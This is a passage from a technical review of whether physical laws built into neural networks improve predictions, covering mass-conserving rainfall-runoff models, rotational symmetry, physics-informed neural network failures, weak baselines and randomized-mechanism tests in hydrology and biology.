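The predicted streamflow is 5 + 4.3 = 9.3 mm, and the model accounts for all 70 mm. However, because of the discard cell, the law sets only an upper limit on streamflow. Over time, the river can carry any amount of water up to what the rain and the initial stores supply. The model can therefore compensate for rainfall records that are too high, but it can do little about records that are too low.

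### Does conserving mass improve predictions?

Rainfall records do contain such errors. In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that this might explain the success of deep learning, because a model that forces rain and streamflow to balance will be wrong if the measurements don't. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, that disagree about how much rain fell. They compared an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and the Sacramento model, a conceptual model that also conserves mass. The table gives median Nash–Sutcliffe scores, where 1 is perfect.

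| Model | Daymet rainfall | NLDAS rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MC-LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sacramento | 0.65 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, the mass constraint lowered the median by 0.01, while the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model was 0.12. With NLDAS, the constraint did not change the median. On another standard score, the LSTM did better than the MC-LSTM in 323 of 531 basins with Daymet, but in only 249 with NLDAS. Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass balance reduces skill overall, but explains only a small part of the conceptual model's disadvantage. The rest must come from its other equations or from how modellers fit it.

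The constraint appears to reduce performance more on one of the study's own measures, mutual information, which is how much a prediction reveals about the observed flow. Over all basins with Daymet data, it was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the MC-LSTM and 0.33 for the Sacramento model, so the constrained network lost about two-fifths of the LSTM's lead over the Sacramento model. The constraint may not account for all of this loss, because the MC-LSTM differs from the LSTM in other ways, such as having half as many cells.

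The rainfall data help explain why flexibility is useful. Daymet probably overestimates rain in the eastern United States, where the Sacramento model predicted far too much streamflow. Yet both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS. Daymet seems to contain more information about streamflow despite its bias, and the networks learned to correct the bias, which varies by location.

This correction improves predictions, but it can also act as a shortcut, because it depends on how a particular dataset estimates rain, not on how water moves through a basin. If the data providers fixed the bias, a network that had learned to discount eastern rainfall would predict too little flow. Frame and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same rainfall product, so their results don't show how large this error would be.

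### Extreme floods

A law should be most useful in conditions that the training data do not cover. In *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues trained models only on years whose largest flood was of a size that occurs at least once every five years on average, then tested them on years with rarer floods. The table compares the results with those from an ordinary split, which used 1981–1995 for training and 1996–2014 for testing. The last column gives the typical error in the highest 2% of flows.

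| Model | Score, ordinary split | Score, rare-flood years | Error in highest flows, rare-flood years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% |
| MC-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% |

Scores tend to be higher in wet years because the flow varies more, so it is more useful to compare models than years. The mass constraint made almost no difference in the ordinary split, but it lowered the score by 0.04 in the rare-flood years. The National Water Model was slightly better than the LSTM at predicting the peaks of floods expected once every 25 to 100 years, but its developers had calibrated it on a period that included extreme years.

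This result surprised Frame and colleagues, who had expected an LSTM to "forget" some of the water in an unusually large storm, while an MC-LSTM would have to store or release it. The MC-LSTM can also send excess water to its discard cell, which may partly explain the result.

They also explain, more generally, that a constraint only removes functions a network could otherwise have learned, so it can help only by making a good function easier to find. But a correct law can do that by ruling out wrong functions, as Karpatne and colleagues argued. Mass balance alone did not help here, although Yang and colleagues' hybrid, which contains many more equations, later did better than LSTMs on the rarest floods.

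### Adding more hydrology

In *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed hydrology improves a mass-conserving model. They started with a single store of soil water and added processes one at a time, such as a limit on how fast rain can soak in. They combined five versions of the soil with four sets of rules for water at the surface and below the soil, and tested the resulting 20 models in 15 American basins. On a score with the same reference points as Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the median rose from 0.62 for the simplest model to 0.77 for the best, while an LSTM scored 0.80.

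When Farmani and colleagues picked the best of the 20 models for each basin, the median rose to 0.81, and the mass-conserving models beat the LSTM in 7 of the 15 basins. But they appear to have picked these models by their test scores, which would give the mass-conserving models an unfair advantage. They also trained each LSTM on only one basin, so it could not learn from the others, and gave it only rainfall and potential evaporation as inputs.

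Performance also depends heavily on choosing the right processes. Letting water drain out of the bottom of the soil raised the score by about 0.38 in snowy basins and 0.16 in dry ones, but lowered it by 0.05 to 0.08 in rainy ones. In one snowy basin, even the best mass-conserving model scored only 0.29, compared with 0.69 for the LSTM. Farmani and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a separate store for snow. The model conserved water but had no good way to hold it as snow until spring, while the LSTM could learn the delay from the data.

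### Rotational symmetry in molecular models

Molecular modelling offers a cleaner test because some of its laws are exact. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and nothing else changes. A network f that always respects this rule is called equivariant, and satisfies

f(rotated input) = rotated f(input).

Modellers can build the rule into the architecture, or they can train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the data (data augmentation).

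AlphaFold 3, a model of proteins and their ligands, leaves out much of the structure built into AlphaFold 2. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report that removing most of the complexity from the part of AlphaFold 2 that predicts atoms' positions had only a modest effect on accuracy. That part also described proteins in terms that were awkward to extend to other molecules. AlphaFold 3 instead learns to recover atoms' positions after random noise is added to them during training, and its architecture has no built-in rotational symmetry.

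AlphaFold 3 also dropped a soft constraint, the carefully tuned penalties its predecessor needed for chemically implausible structures. Abramson and colleagues found these unnecessary because training the network to remove small amounts of noise already teaches it how neighbouring atoms fit together. AlphaFold 3 placed ligands far more accurately than Vina, a traditional docking program, even though Vina used information from the protein's solved structure.

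This is a major success for a less constrained model, but it is weak evidence about symmetry because the developers changed many things at once. The model also tended to predict plausible structure in parts of proteins that have none, and the developers had to add training examples to reduce this. Masters and colleagues' tests with altered binding sites showed that accurate predictions don't rule out shortcuts.

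In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues isolated the effect of symmetry in a different task. They simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding, and trained two transformers to predict where each object would be a moment later. One was a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and the other had built-in symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections.

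With little data, the symmetric network did much better, as expected. Data augmentation closed this gap when the standard network trained on the same examples thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, however, the symmetric network still had about half the error for the same amount of computation. The best error L for a training budget of C arithmetic operations followed

L = 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard network
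L = 0.14/C^0.236 for the symmetric network.

According to the first formula, the standard network needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, so the symmetric network's advantage is large. Sutton's argument implies that this advantage should disappear with scale. Taken literally, the formulas support him. The standard network's error is 2.3 times the symmetric network's at 10^16 operations and 1.8 times at 10^19, and the curves would meet near 10^27. But that is far beyond the range of the experiments, and the difference between the two exponents is within the statistical uncertainty. Brehmer and colleagues also counted idealised operations, and symmetric networks often run less efficiently on real hardware.

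Even the standard network had some physics built in. Both networks moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved predictions substantially in early tests. Data augmentation also relies on human knowledge, because someone has to know that rotating a scene leaves the physics unchanged. It puts that knowledge into the data instead of the architecture, much as an expert can add counterexamples to break a shortcut.

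*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect learned symmetry more than the architecture does. But in every class of model it studied, the symmetry held less well on test data and in new conditions than on the training data.

### Forces that create energy

Data augmentation can't teach every law. Chemists simulate molecules by repeatedly computing the force on each atom and moving the atoms a tiny step. Traditionally, a model predicts the energy V of the whole arrangement and computes the force on atom j as

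f_j = −∂V/∂r_j,

where r_j is the atom's position. Forces of this kind are called conservative. They do no net work when the atoms move around a closed loop and return to their starting positions, so a simulation cannot gain energy by going round in circles.

Some recent models predict the forces directly instead of computing them as the derivative of the energy, which makes the models two to three times faster to run. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) argues that these models should be used with great care. Researchers can teach a model rotational symmetry by rotating the training data, but they can't teach it energy conservation with a similar transformation, because energy conservation depends on how the forces change from one arrangement of atoms to the next.

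A simple example shows why a small violation matters. Suppose a spring pulls a particle of mass 1 towards the origin with force (−x, −y), and a model predicts

(−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x).

The error is only 1% of the true force at every point, so the model would do very well on a test of individual forces. But when the particle moves anticlockwise around a circle of radius r, the extra force always points in its direction of motion. This force does 2π × 0.01 × r² of work per turn, about 6% of the particle's energy, so the energy doubles after about 11 turns.

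Bigi and colleagues found corresponding problems in realistic simulations, including several kinds of instability. When chemists search for a molecule's most stable shape, non-conservative forces can also push the atoms around a loop forever. Penalizing violations of energy conservation is impractical, because measuring them exactly takes about three model evaluations per atom.

Developers can combine both approaches by first training a model to predict forces directly, which takes little compute, and then fine-tuning it to also compute conservative forces from an energy. During a simulation, the model mostly uses the faster direct forces, and it uses the conservative forces to prevent unphysical effects. This keeps nearly all of the speed gained from direct forces.

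Mass balance raises the same problem in long climate simulations. Frame and colleagues are sceptical of the constraint for single basins, but they say a model of the whole Earth must enforce it because small unexplained losses could eventually drain all the simulated planet's water.

### When data are few

Supporters of flexible models accept that structure can help when data are scarce. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Nearing and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM did not perform best in every basin, and that for groundwater, where data are often scarcer, a physical model outperformed several simple machine-learning models.

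*Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* tested this by training a separate model for each basin. With three years of records, the water-balance constraint made results more stable across random starting weights in 85% of basins. It also improved predictions in 67% of basins when models trained on the driest years were tested on the wettest. A later study, *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction* (2024), also found that the constraint makes LSTMs more robust.

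A referee of the first study objected that LSTMs need data from many basins to work well, so the constraint may only have compensated for poor training. This makes the concession narrower than it appears. Three years of records from one river are too few only if the model has to learn from that river alone, and hydrologists can usually add records from hundreds of others. Researchers who study a rare disease or a new material may have no comparable data to add.

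## Does the trained network obey the law it was given?

The case for building a law into a model depends on the trained model following it. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) can finish training with a small penalty for violating the law and still give a wrong solution.

### How a wrong solution gets a small penalty

A standard test case is the convection equation

u_t + β u_x = 0,

which describes a pattern moving at speed β without changing shape. The pattern starts as sin x on the interval from 0 to 2π, and whatever leaves at one end re-enters at the other. The exact solution is sin(x − βt).

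Any constant also satisfies the equation, because its derivatives are zero. It meets the boundary condition too, since it has the same value at both ends, and fails only the initial condition. A network that outputs zero everywhere therefore has a loss of 0.5, the average of sin² x, all of it from the initial condition.

The network can avoid even this 0.5. Suppose the collocation points, where training measures violations of the equation, lie at t = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and so on. The network's output can equal sin x at t = 0, fall to zero by t = 0.04 and stay there. The loss is then zero, although the solution is wrong almost everywhere. In *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, He and Yuan (2026) cite a theorem that, for any finite set of collocation points, infinitely many functions satisfy the equation at every point in the set and violate it almost everywhere else.

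This failure resembles a shortcut but is easier to detect, because the modeller of a PINN can compute the residual at as many new points as needed. An ordinary test could not reveal the shortcut in the X-ray case. The failure is therefore closer to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but not new examples of the same kind.

### The 2021 experiments

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed how easily PINNs fail. Besides convection, they studied a reaction equation, which describes growth that levels off, and a version in which the growing substance also spreads:

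u_t = ρu(1 − u)
u_t = νu_xx + ρu(1 − u).

The tests used a physics-informed neural network (PINN) with four layers of 50 neurons, tried many learning rates and averaged results over at least ten random starts. The PINN solved the convection equation only up to a speed β of about 10, at which the pattern crosses the interval just 1.6 times during the simulated period. On the reaction equation with ρ = 5, its output was close to zero everywhere.

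Krishnapriyan and colleagues then plotted how the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. This loss landscape was smooth at β = 1 but became rugged as β increased. Reducing the coefficient on the physics penalty made the landscape smoother, but the solutions then violated the equation.

Part of the difficulty comes from the derivatives in the penalty. On a grid with N points per unit of length, a ripple of height h between neighbouring points changes the slope by about hN and the residual by about βhN. The squared residual therefore grows with (βN)², which is 9 million for β = 30 and N = 100. Tiny ripples can dominate the loss and make the overall shape of the solution hard to improve.

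The same architecture learned the right answer with two other training procedures, so the network was large enough to represent it. One procedure was a curriculum, which trained the network at a low β and then started training at a slightly higher β from the resulting weights. The other divided the simulated period into short segments and used the end of each as the initial condition for the next. The table gives relative errors, which are the size of the error as a percentage of the size of the true solution.

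| Remedy | Problem | Ordinary PINN | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Convection, β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| Curriculum | Convection, β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% |
| Time segments | Convection, β = 40 | 83% | 24% |
| Time segments | Reaction, ρ = 5 | 98% | 7.1% |
| Time segments | Reaction and diffusion, ρ = 5, ν = 5 | 94% | 2.4% |

The ordinary PINN has two error values at β = 40 because the time-segment test used more collocation points. Both remedies helped greatly, but a curriculum requires the modeller to know which coefficient makes the problem hard, and an error of 24% is still too large for most purposes.

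### Does training stop too early?

Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that training gets stuck in a poor region of the loss landscape. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FP64 is All You Need* that it instead stops too early. Most PINN researchers use the L-BFGS optimiser, which in a common software package stops when a step changes the result by less than 10⁻⁷. But researchers usually train networks in single precision, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Rounding can therefore hide small improvements, so the optimiser stops as if it had converged.

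Double precision stores numbers much more finely, with a spacing of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of network in both formats on a grid of 10,201 collocation points. Besides convection at β = 50 and reaction at ρ = 5, they tested a wave equation, which describes a vibrating string, and the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solution develops sharp edges.

| Equation | Error, single precision | Error, double precision | Loss, single precision | Loss, double precision |
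|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 76% | 0.7% | 0.013 | 0.000005 |
| Reaction | 98% | 5.0% | 0.199 | 0.00001 |
| Wave | 28% | 0.8% | 0.017 | 0.00004 |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 5.5% | 0.470 | 0.00001 |

They also took a network that had failed on the convection equation and continued training it in double precision. The error dropped steeply, while the loss fell only slightly further. The loss did not rise first, as it would have had to if a barrier had separated the wrong solution from the right one. In single precision, all 2,000 random starts they tried on this equation failed.

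The losses in the table don't quite fit the usual description of these failures as wrong solutions with a loss near zero. For convection, a loss of 0.013 looks small but is about 2,700 times the loss in double precision. For the reaction equation, the failed networks had a loss of 0.199. A network that outputs zero everywhere would have a loss of about 0.22 from the initial condition alone, assuming equal weights, so the failed networks had barely fitted the initial condition and their high loss was a sign of the failure.

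The two explanations are partly compatible. A badly scaled loss makes progress slow, and slow progress produces the tiny improvements that rounding hides.

### Tests of the precision explanation

A 2026 study by He and Yuan only partly supports the precision explanation. They trained ordinary PINNs from the same five random starts in both formats. The table gives the relative error for each start.

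| Equation and precision | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 | Start 4 | Start 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, single | 100% | 90% | 81% | 91% | 80% |
| Convection, double | 8.0% | 74% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Reaction, single | 98% | 98% | 7.9% | 98% | 97% |
| Reaction, double | 5.5% | 6.5% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

He and Yuan count an error below 5% as a success, so double precision succeeded from only one of five starts on each equation. They conclude that it rarely fixes a failed network on its own. But with a limit of 10%, it would have succeeded from four starts on convection and all five on reaction. Their data therefore support Xu and colleagues more than the success counts suggest, although one convection run still failed badly.

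The results for the wave equation were less clear. Over ten starts, double precision reduced the median error from 12.5% to 4.5%, but three starts succeeded only in single precision and five only in double. For convection, He and Yuan also varied the stopping rule, using a different training program. With the usual threshold of 10⁻⁷, the median error was about 100% in both formats. A threshold of 10⁻⁹ reduced it to 72% in single precision and 31% in double, which suggests that rounding and the stopping rule both matter. But only one start in five succeeded under any setting, and in double precision the stricter rule increased the typical running time from 2 to 43 minutes.

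*Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026) likewise found that double precision reduced the error on another equation about tenfold, but made training much slower.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, instead attribute the failures to overfitting. They measured the residual on 10,000 random points not used in training. When a PINN failed on the convection or wave equation, the loss on the training (collocation) points fell while the loss on the new points stayed high. Plots showed that the residual dipped exactly at the training points.

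If this explanation is right, double precision should fail when there are few collocation points, because the network can then fit them individually. On the wave equation, double precision did fail with 144 points, although it had succeeded with 10,201.

One remedy is to penalise the slope of the residual as well as its size. Suppose the collocation points are at t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the residual is sin(10πt), which is zero at each of them. The usual penalty is then zero, although the average squared residual over all times is 0.5. The slope at each point is 10π or −10π, and its square is about 987, so the new penalty is large.

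With this addition, the network solved the wave equation from the same 144 points. In double precision, its average error was at most 0.04% on each of Xu and colleagues' four equations, using 444 to 4,396 points in total instead of more than 10,000. On the convection equation, the addition also worked in single precision, as did an ordinary penalty on large weights.

For the Allen–Cahn equation, by contrast, the losses on training points and new points both stayed high in single precision, so the network was not overfitting. Switching to double precision was enough to fix the high losses. Networks can thus fail on different equations for different reasons, and comparing the two losses helps distinguish those reasons.

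### Constraints instead of penalties

Another approach changes how training combines the law with the initial and boundary conditions. In an ordinary PINN, the modeller must choose a weight for each term in the loss. Basir and Senocak (2022), in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, blame many failures on terms of very different sizes. One of their test problems is u_xx = f, whose solution is sin(15πx). If a network outputs zero everywhere, its average squared residual is about 2.5 million, while a boundary error as large as the solution adds only about 1. Training can therefore neglect the boundary, even though the equation has no unique solution without it.

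They use constrained optimization, which minimises the residual subject to the condition that the boundary errors are zero. If cᵢ is the squared error at boundary point i, the training loss is

L = Σr² + Σλᵢcᵢ + (μ/2)Σcᵢ².

Here μ is a fixed number or one that rises to a set limit, and each λᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a separate weight for one boundary point. The network's weights change to reduce L, and the multipliers then change according to

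λᵢ ← λᵢ + μcᵢ.

The weight on a point therefore keeps rising as long as the network does not satisfy the condition there, and nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. On the problem above, the ordinary PINN failed, while this method had an error of 0.96%.

Basir (2022), in *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, applied a version of the method to convection at β = 40 and got an error of 0.006%, compared with the 5.3% that Krishnapriyan and colleagues reported for their curriculum. Basir took the 5.3% figure from their paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

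Training can fail even when the terms are balanced. Basir also tested an equation whose solution drops almost vertically beside the boundary. The earlier constrained method matched the boundary values but failed in between, although the same network easily learned the solution when trained on its exact values. Basir attributes the failure to the equation's second derivative, which amplifies small errors in the network's output. A slight random change to a trained PINN's weights increased the training gradients by almost five orders of magnitude. Basir then rewrote the equation with only first derivatives, using a second network output and an extra constraint to link the two outputs, and the error fell to 0.003%.

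Constrained optimization does not provide a hard constraint in this report's sense. Its multipliers apply only at sampled points, and how closely the network meets the conditions there depends on training.

### Weak baselines

Most of these studies compare a remedied PINN with one that fails, on equations that conventional numerical solvers handle well. A PINN that improves a hundredfold on the failed one can still perform far worse than such a solver.

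McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined this problem in research that uses machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. They found 82 papers that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a conventional one. Of these, 76 reported that the learned solver did better and four that it did worse.

McGreivy and Hakim consider a comparison fair only if it uses an efficient conventional method and compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise, a fast, rough network can look impressive next to a slow, very precise solver. By this standard, 60 of the 76 favourable papers (79%) had a weak baseline, two possibly did, and 14 were fair. McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, which beat the learned solver in seven.

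McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of these counts because researchers already knew that conventional methods solve a fully specified equation orders of magnitude faster. PINNs have had more success at inverse problems, such as estimating unknown coefficients from measurements, but they do not appear to outperform the alternatives there either.

### Using a penalty to exclude unwanted solutions

Anyone who relies on a penalty should measure violations at new points, because a solution can break the law in a region that training never sampled. If that region covers a thousandth of the domain, the chance that 1,000 random points all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. With 10,000 points, the chance is about 0.005%.

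It also helps to measure each condition separately. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, trained pairs of networks on problems with two linked quantities, such as a function u and its slope q. One network in each pair computed q from u, so the link always held. The other produced both quantities and was penalized when they broke the link. In 53 of 64 pairs, the second network had the smaller residual in the main equation but violated the link, so a modeller who compared only residuals would have chosen it. The penalty had a weight of only 0.001, which makes this result less surprising, but a modeller could not have told from the residual alone that the weight was too low.

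How small a violation must be for the solution to be accurate depends on the equation. For convection, the error at a point moving with the pattern changes at a rate equal to the residual. If the network meets the initial and boundary conditions and the residual never exceeds 0.01, the error after one unit of time is at most 0.01. The reaction equation with ρ = 5 can turn a small initial error into a large one. If the true starting value is 0 and the network starts at 0.01, it reaches 0.6 after one unit of time even if it follows the equation perfectly from then on. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a PINN for a substance that drifts and spreads had a residual near zero but a clearly wrong solution.

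Penalties against shortcuts are harder to check. In the drug example, a modeller could penalise a network whenever its prediction changes with the ward. But if the network infers the ward from other inputs, the measured violation can be zero while the shortcut remains.

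## Would a wrong mechanism have worked as well?

A network's accuracy may not come from the law built into it, even if the network satisfies that law perfectly. Building in a mechanism can also remove connections, add a memory, smooth the output or make training easier, and a false mechanism might do all of this equally well. Beating a plain network is therefore not enough to show that the mechanism's scientific content helps.

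The wrong-mechanism test replaces the mechanism with a false or random one and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose a plain network scores 70, a network with the real mechanism scores 80, and one with a false mechanism scores 79. Only one point of the ten-point gain over the plain network depends on the mechanism being true.

Testing a wrong mechanism can also indicate whether the true one prevents shortcuts. If the learned part of a model can fit the data despite a false mechanism, it can probably bypass a true one too, and the mechanism then does little to limit which cues the learned part uses.

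### Three models of a river

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, ran this test on 671 river basins in Great Britain. Each of their hybrids joins an LSTM to a model made of water stores. The LSTM takes the weather and the basin's attributes as input and sets all the store model's parameters each day.

They compared three store models. The realistic one has stores for snow, soil, and the fast, intermediate and slow routes to the river. The bucket model has a single store. In the nonsense model, rain goes straight into the slow groundwater store, then moves through the intermediate store and up into the soil before reaching the river.

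The researchers trained the models on records from 1980 to 1997 and tested them on the same basins from 1998 to 2008. The table gives median Nash–Sutcliffe scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Store model | Fixed parameters | Parameters set daily by an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 |
| None (plain LSTM) | – | 0.865 |

No hybrid beat the plain LSTM, and the one that came closest contained almost no hydrology. With fixed parameters, the realistic model beat the nonsense model by 0.236. When an LSTM set the parameters, the margin shrank to 0.038, and the nonsense hybrid did better than the realistic model with fixed parameters.

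The remaining gap suggests that the order of the stores still matters a little. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with similar scores, and gives another explanation for the gap. Training pushed the delays in the nonsense model's first two stores down to the lowest values allowed, so wider limits might have closed more of the gap.

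Errors in the weather data explain part of the hybrids' shortfall. In the 2024 experiment, the realistic hybrid scored below zero in 44 basins and the LSTM in three. Of those 44 basins, 37 were also among the worst for the realistic model on its own. Like the mass-conserving LSTM, the hybrid has limited ability to correct for errors in rainfall records.

The nonsense model is partly right because, like the realistic model, it conserves water, stores it for a while and loses some to evaporation. The comparison therefore tests how the stores are arranged, not whether mass is conserved.

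### How the network bypassed a store

In one basin, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues traced how the LSTM had made the nonsense model work. The model's soil store follows the same kind of rule as HBV's. A share (S/S_max)^β of the incoming water passes through, where S is the amount of water in the soil and S_max is the soil's capacity. Any water above S_max also leaves at once.

Suppose the soil contains 80 mm of water, its capacity is 400 mm and β is 2. The share is then 0.04, so 0.4 mm of a 10 mm inflow passes through and 9.6 mm stays. If the network sets the capacity to 80 mm instead, the share is 1 and all 10 mm passes through. If evaporation then lowers the content to 75 mm, the network can lower the capacity to 75 mm too. If it always matches the capacity to the content, the store never retains any inflow.

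The trained network did almost exactly this. With fixed parameters, the nonsense model had a soil capacity of 398.6 mm. In the hybrid, the capacity averaged 83.5 mm and closely followed the soil's water content from day to day. The network also kept the content of the groundwater store nearly constant, so that store released about as much as it received. Together, these changes made the three stores in a row behave roughly like one store with a delay.

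The hybrid still conserved water at every step, just as the drug model in the earlier example satisfied its equation while the ward determined k. The network also changed the realistic model in the same basin, leaving its groundwater store unused and sending most of the water along the fast route. The predicted flow hardly changed, so comparing flows would not have revealed this.

The bucket model may have succeeded partly because a flow record reveals little about a basin's stores. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) built models of 513 basins from the same mass-conserving units, arranged either as traditional hydrological models or as more flexible networks. The two approaches selected the same arrangement in only 173 basins, but the same number of stores, one or two, in 386. The number of stores therefore seems more identifiable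 from flow records than the way water moves between them.

### Measuring the network's activity

A network joined to the right equations should have little left to do. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measure its activity by entropy, which is higher when values are more widely spread:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

where p(x) is the probability density of the value x. If a parameter takes every value in an interval of width w equally often, then p = 1/w and H = log w. The entropy is 0 for a width of 1 and −2.3 for a width of 0.1.

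The entropies of independent parameters add up, so a model could appear less active just because it has an unnecessary parameter. For example, a spare parameter that stays within an interval of width 0.01 adds −4.6 to the total. The researchers therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the parameters. All the models of British basins have 64 hidden states, each between −1 and 1, so their entropies are comparable.

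They first checked the measure on artificial data. They took real rainfall and evaporation records and computed the streamflow from a single store with outflow

Q = S^β/k,

using β = 1.2 and k = 24. They then trained an LSTM alone and several hybrids on this streamflow. All of them reproduced it almost perfectly, so their scores could not show which one contained the right equations.

The parameters could distinguish the true equations from wrong ones. In the hybrid with the true equations, the network learned the true parameter values and barely changed them. In a hybrid that wrongly made the outflow proportional to S, the network compensated by raising k when the flow was low and reducing it when the flow was high. Another hybrid contained the true equations plus an unnecessary threshold, which the network set to zero. The entropy of the hidden states was lowest for the true equations,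 followed by the version with the threshold, the plain LSTM and finally the hybrids with wrong equations. Entropy above the plain LSTM's therefore suggests that the equations make the task harder.

By this standard, the equations rarely helped in the British basins. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, and the realistic hybrid had the lowest in only eight. Median entropy was −151 for the LSTM, −128 for the nonsense hybrid, −113 for the realistic hybrid and −111 for the bucket hybrid.

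But these medians show a weakness of the measure. Among the hybrids, the nonsense model had the lowest entropy but the worst score, and the bucket had the highest entropy but the best score. Low entropy can mean that the equations are right, or that the network can easily bypass them. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend inspecting the parameters as well. They also designed the measure for models that predict equally well, but these models do not, and the artificial data had no noise. The traced parameters are therefore better evidence than the entropy ranking.

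They also ran each store model with fixed parameters and fed its output to an LSTM as extra input. None of these combinations beat the plain LSTM. The nonsense model's output lowered the LSTM's entropy in nearly 80% of basins, more often than the realistic model's did, so a drop in entropy does not show that the added physics is sound.

### Randomized pathways

Biologists have run the test on networks that predict disease from gene activity. A pathway is a group of genes or proteins that work together in a cell function, and public databases list thousands of them. In a typical pathway-informed network, each input is a gene, each unit in the next layer is a pathway, and a gene connects only to the pathways that include it. Such a network is called sparse because it has only a small share of the possible connections. With 1,000 genes and 100 pathways of 20 genes each, the layer has 2,000 connections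 instead of 100,000.

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested whether these networks' results came from the biology or the sparsity. They made a randomized version of each of 15 published models. In the example above, every pathway unit would keep its 20 connections, but to genes picked at random. For models that represent pathways as graphs or images, they randomized the links or the genes while keeping their number the same. They trained each version 20 times on different random splits of the data.

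In 12 of the 15 models, the real and random versions did not differ significantly. In the other three, DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN, the random version was significantly better. The table shows six of the models. The ranking score is the one from the X-ray study, and concordance is the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients survives longer. On both measures, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

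| Model and task | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASNet, long or short survival | Ranking score | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PINNet, Alzheimer's disease | Ranking score | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG, cancer recurrence | Ranking score | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN, drug sensitivity | Share of variation explained | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN, survival | Concordance | 0.632 | 0.645 |
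| AutoSurv, survival | Concordance | 0.734 | 0.732 |

The comparisons for PASNet and PINNet could not have shown much, because PASNet did little better than guessing and PINNet was already close to perfect. But the pattern holds across very different models. The procedure also favoured the real pathways, because the researchers used training settings chosen for the original models. They tried 30 different randomizations on five of the models, so the results for those five did not depend on a single lucky randomization.

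Caranzano and colleagues also tested whether pathways make a network easier to interpret, as supporters often say. Of the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG, 21 had known links to tumours, compared with 20 in its random version.

When the researchers varied the share of removed connections between 60% and 99%, two of five models did significantly better at a level of sparsity other than the one the pathways implied. They suggest that pathway databases omit many important genes and do not record how pathways change during disease.

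Each model's training and test patients came from the same data. Real pathways might still help at a new hospital, where chance links between genes and disease no longer hold, but this experiment could not test that.

Most papers on biologically wired networks do not report comparisons that could show whether the results depend on the biology or only on the wiring. The review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* counted 54 papers that compared such a network with an ordinary one, but only 22 that compared it with another biologically informed design.

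### Tests in which the content mattered

Other biological models have passed the test. *NetNorM*, published in 2017, predicts cancer survival from a patient's mutations and a map of interacting genes. Its developers shuffled the gene names on the map ten times but kept its shape. The real map did significantly better than all ten shuffled maps for a skin cancer, and better than eight of the ten for a lung cancer.

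The way researchers randomize a network affects what the test can show. *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* describes a test that compares a true biological network with one whose links are random. The random network has the same total number of links but not the same number at each node, so if the true network did better, part of its advantage could come from its shape. Shuffling only the names of the nodes, as in *NetNorM*, avoids this problem because it keeps the shape the same.

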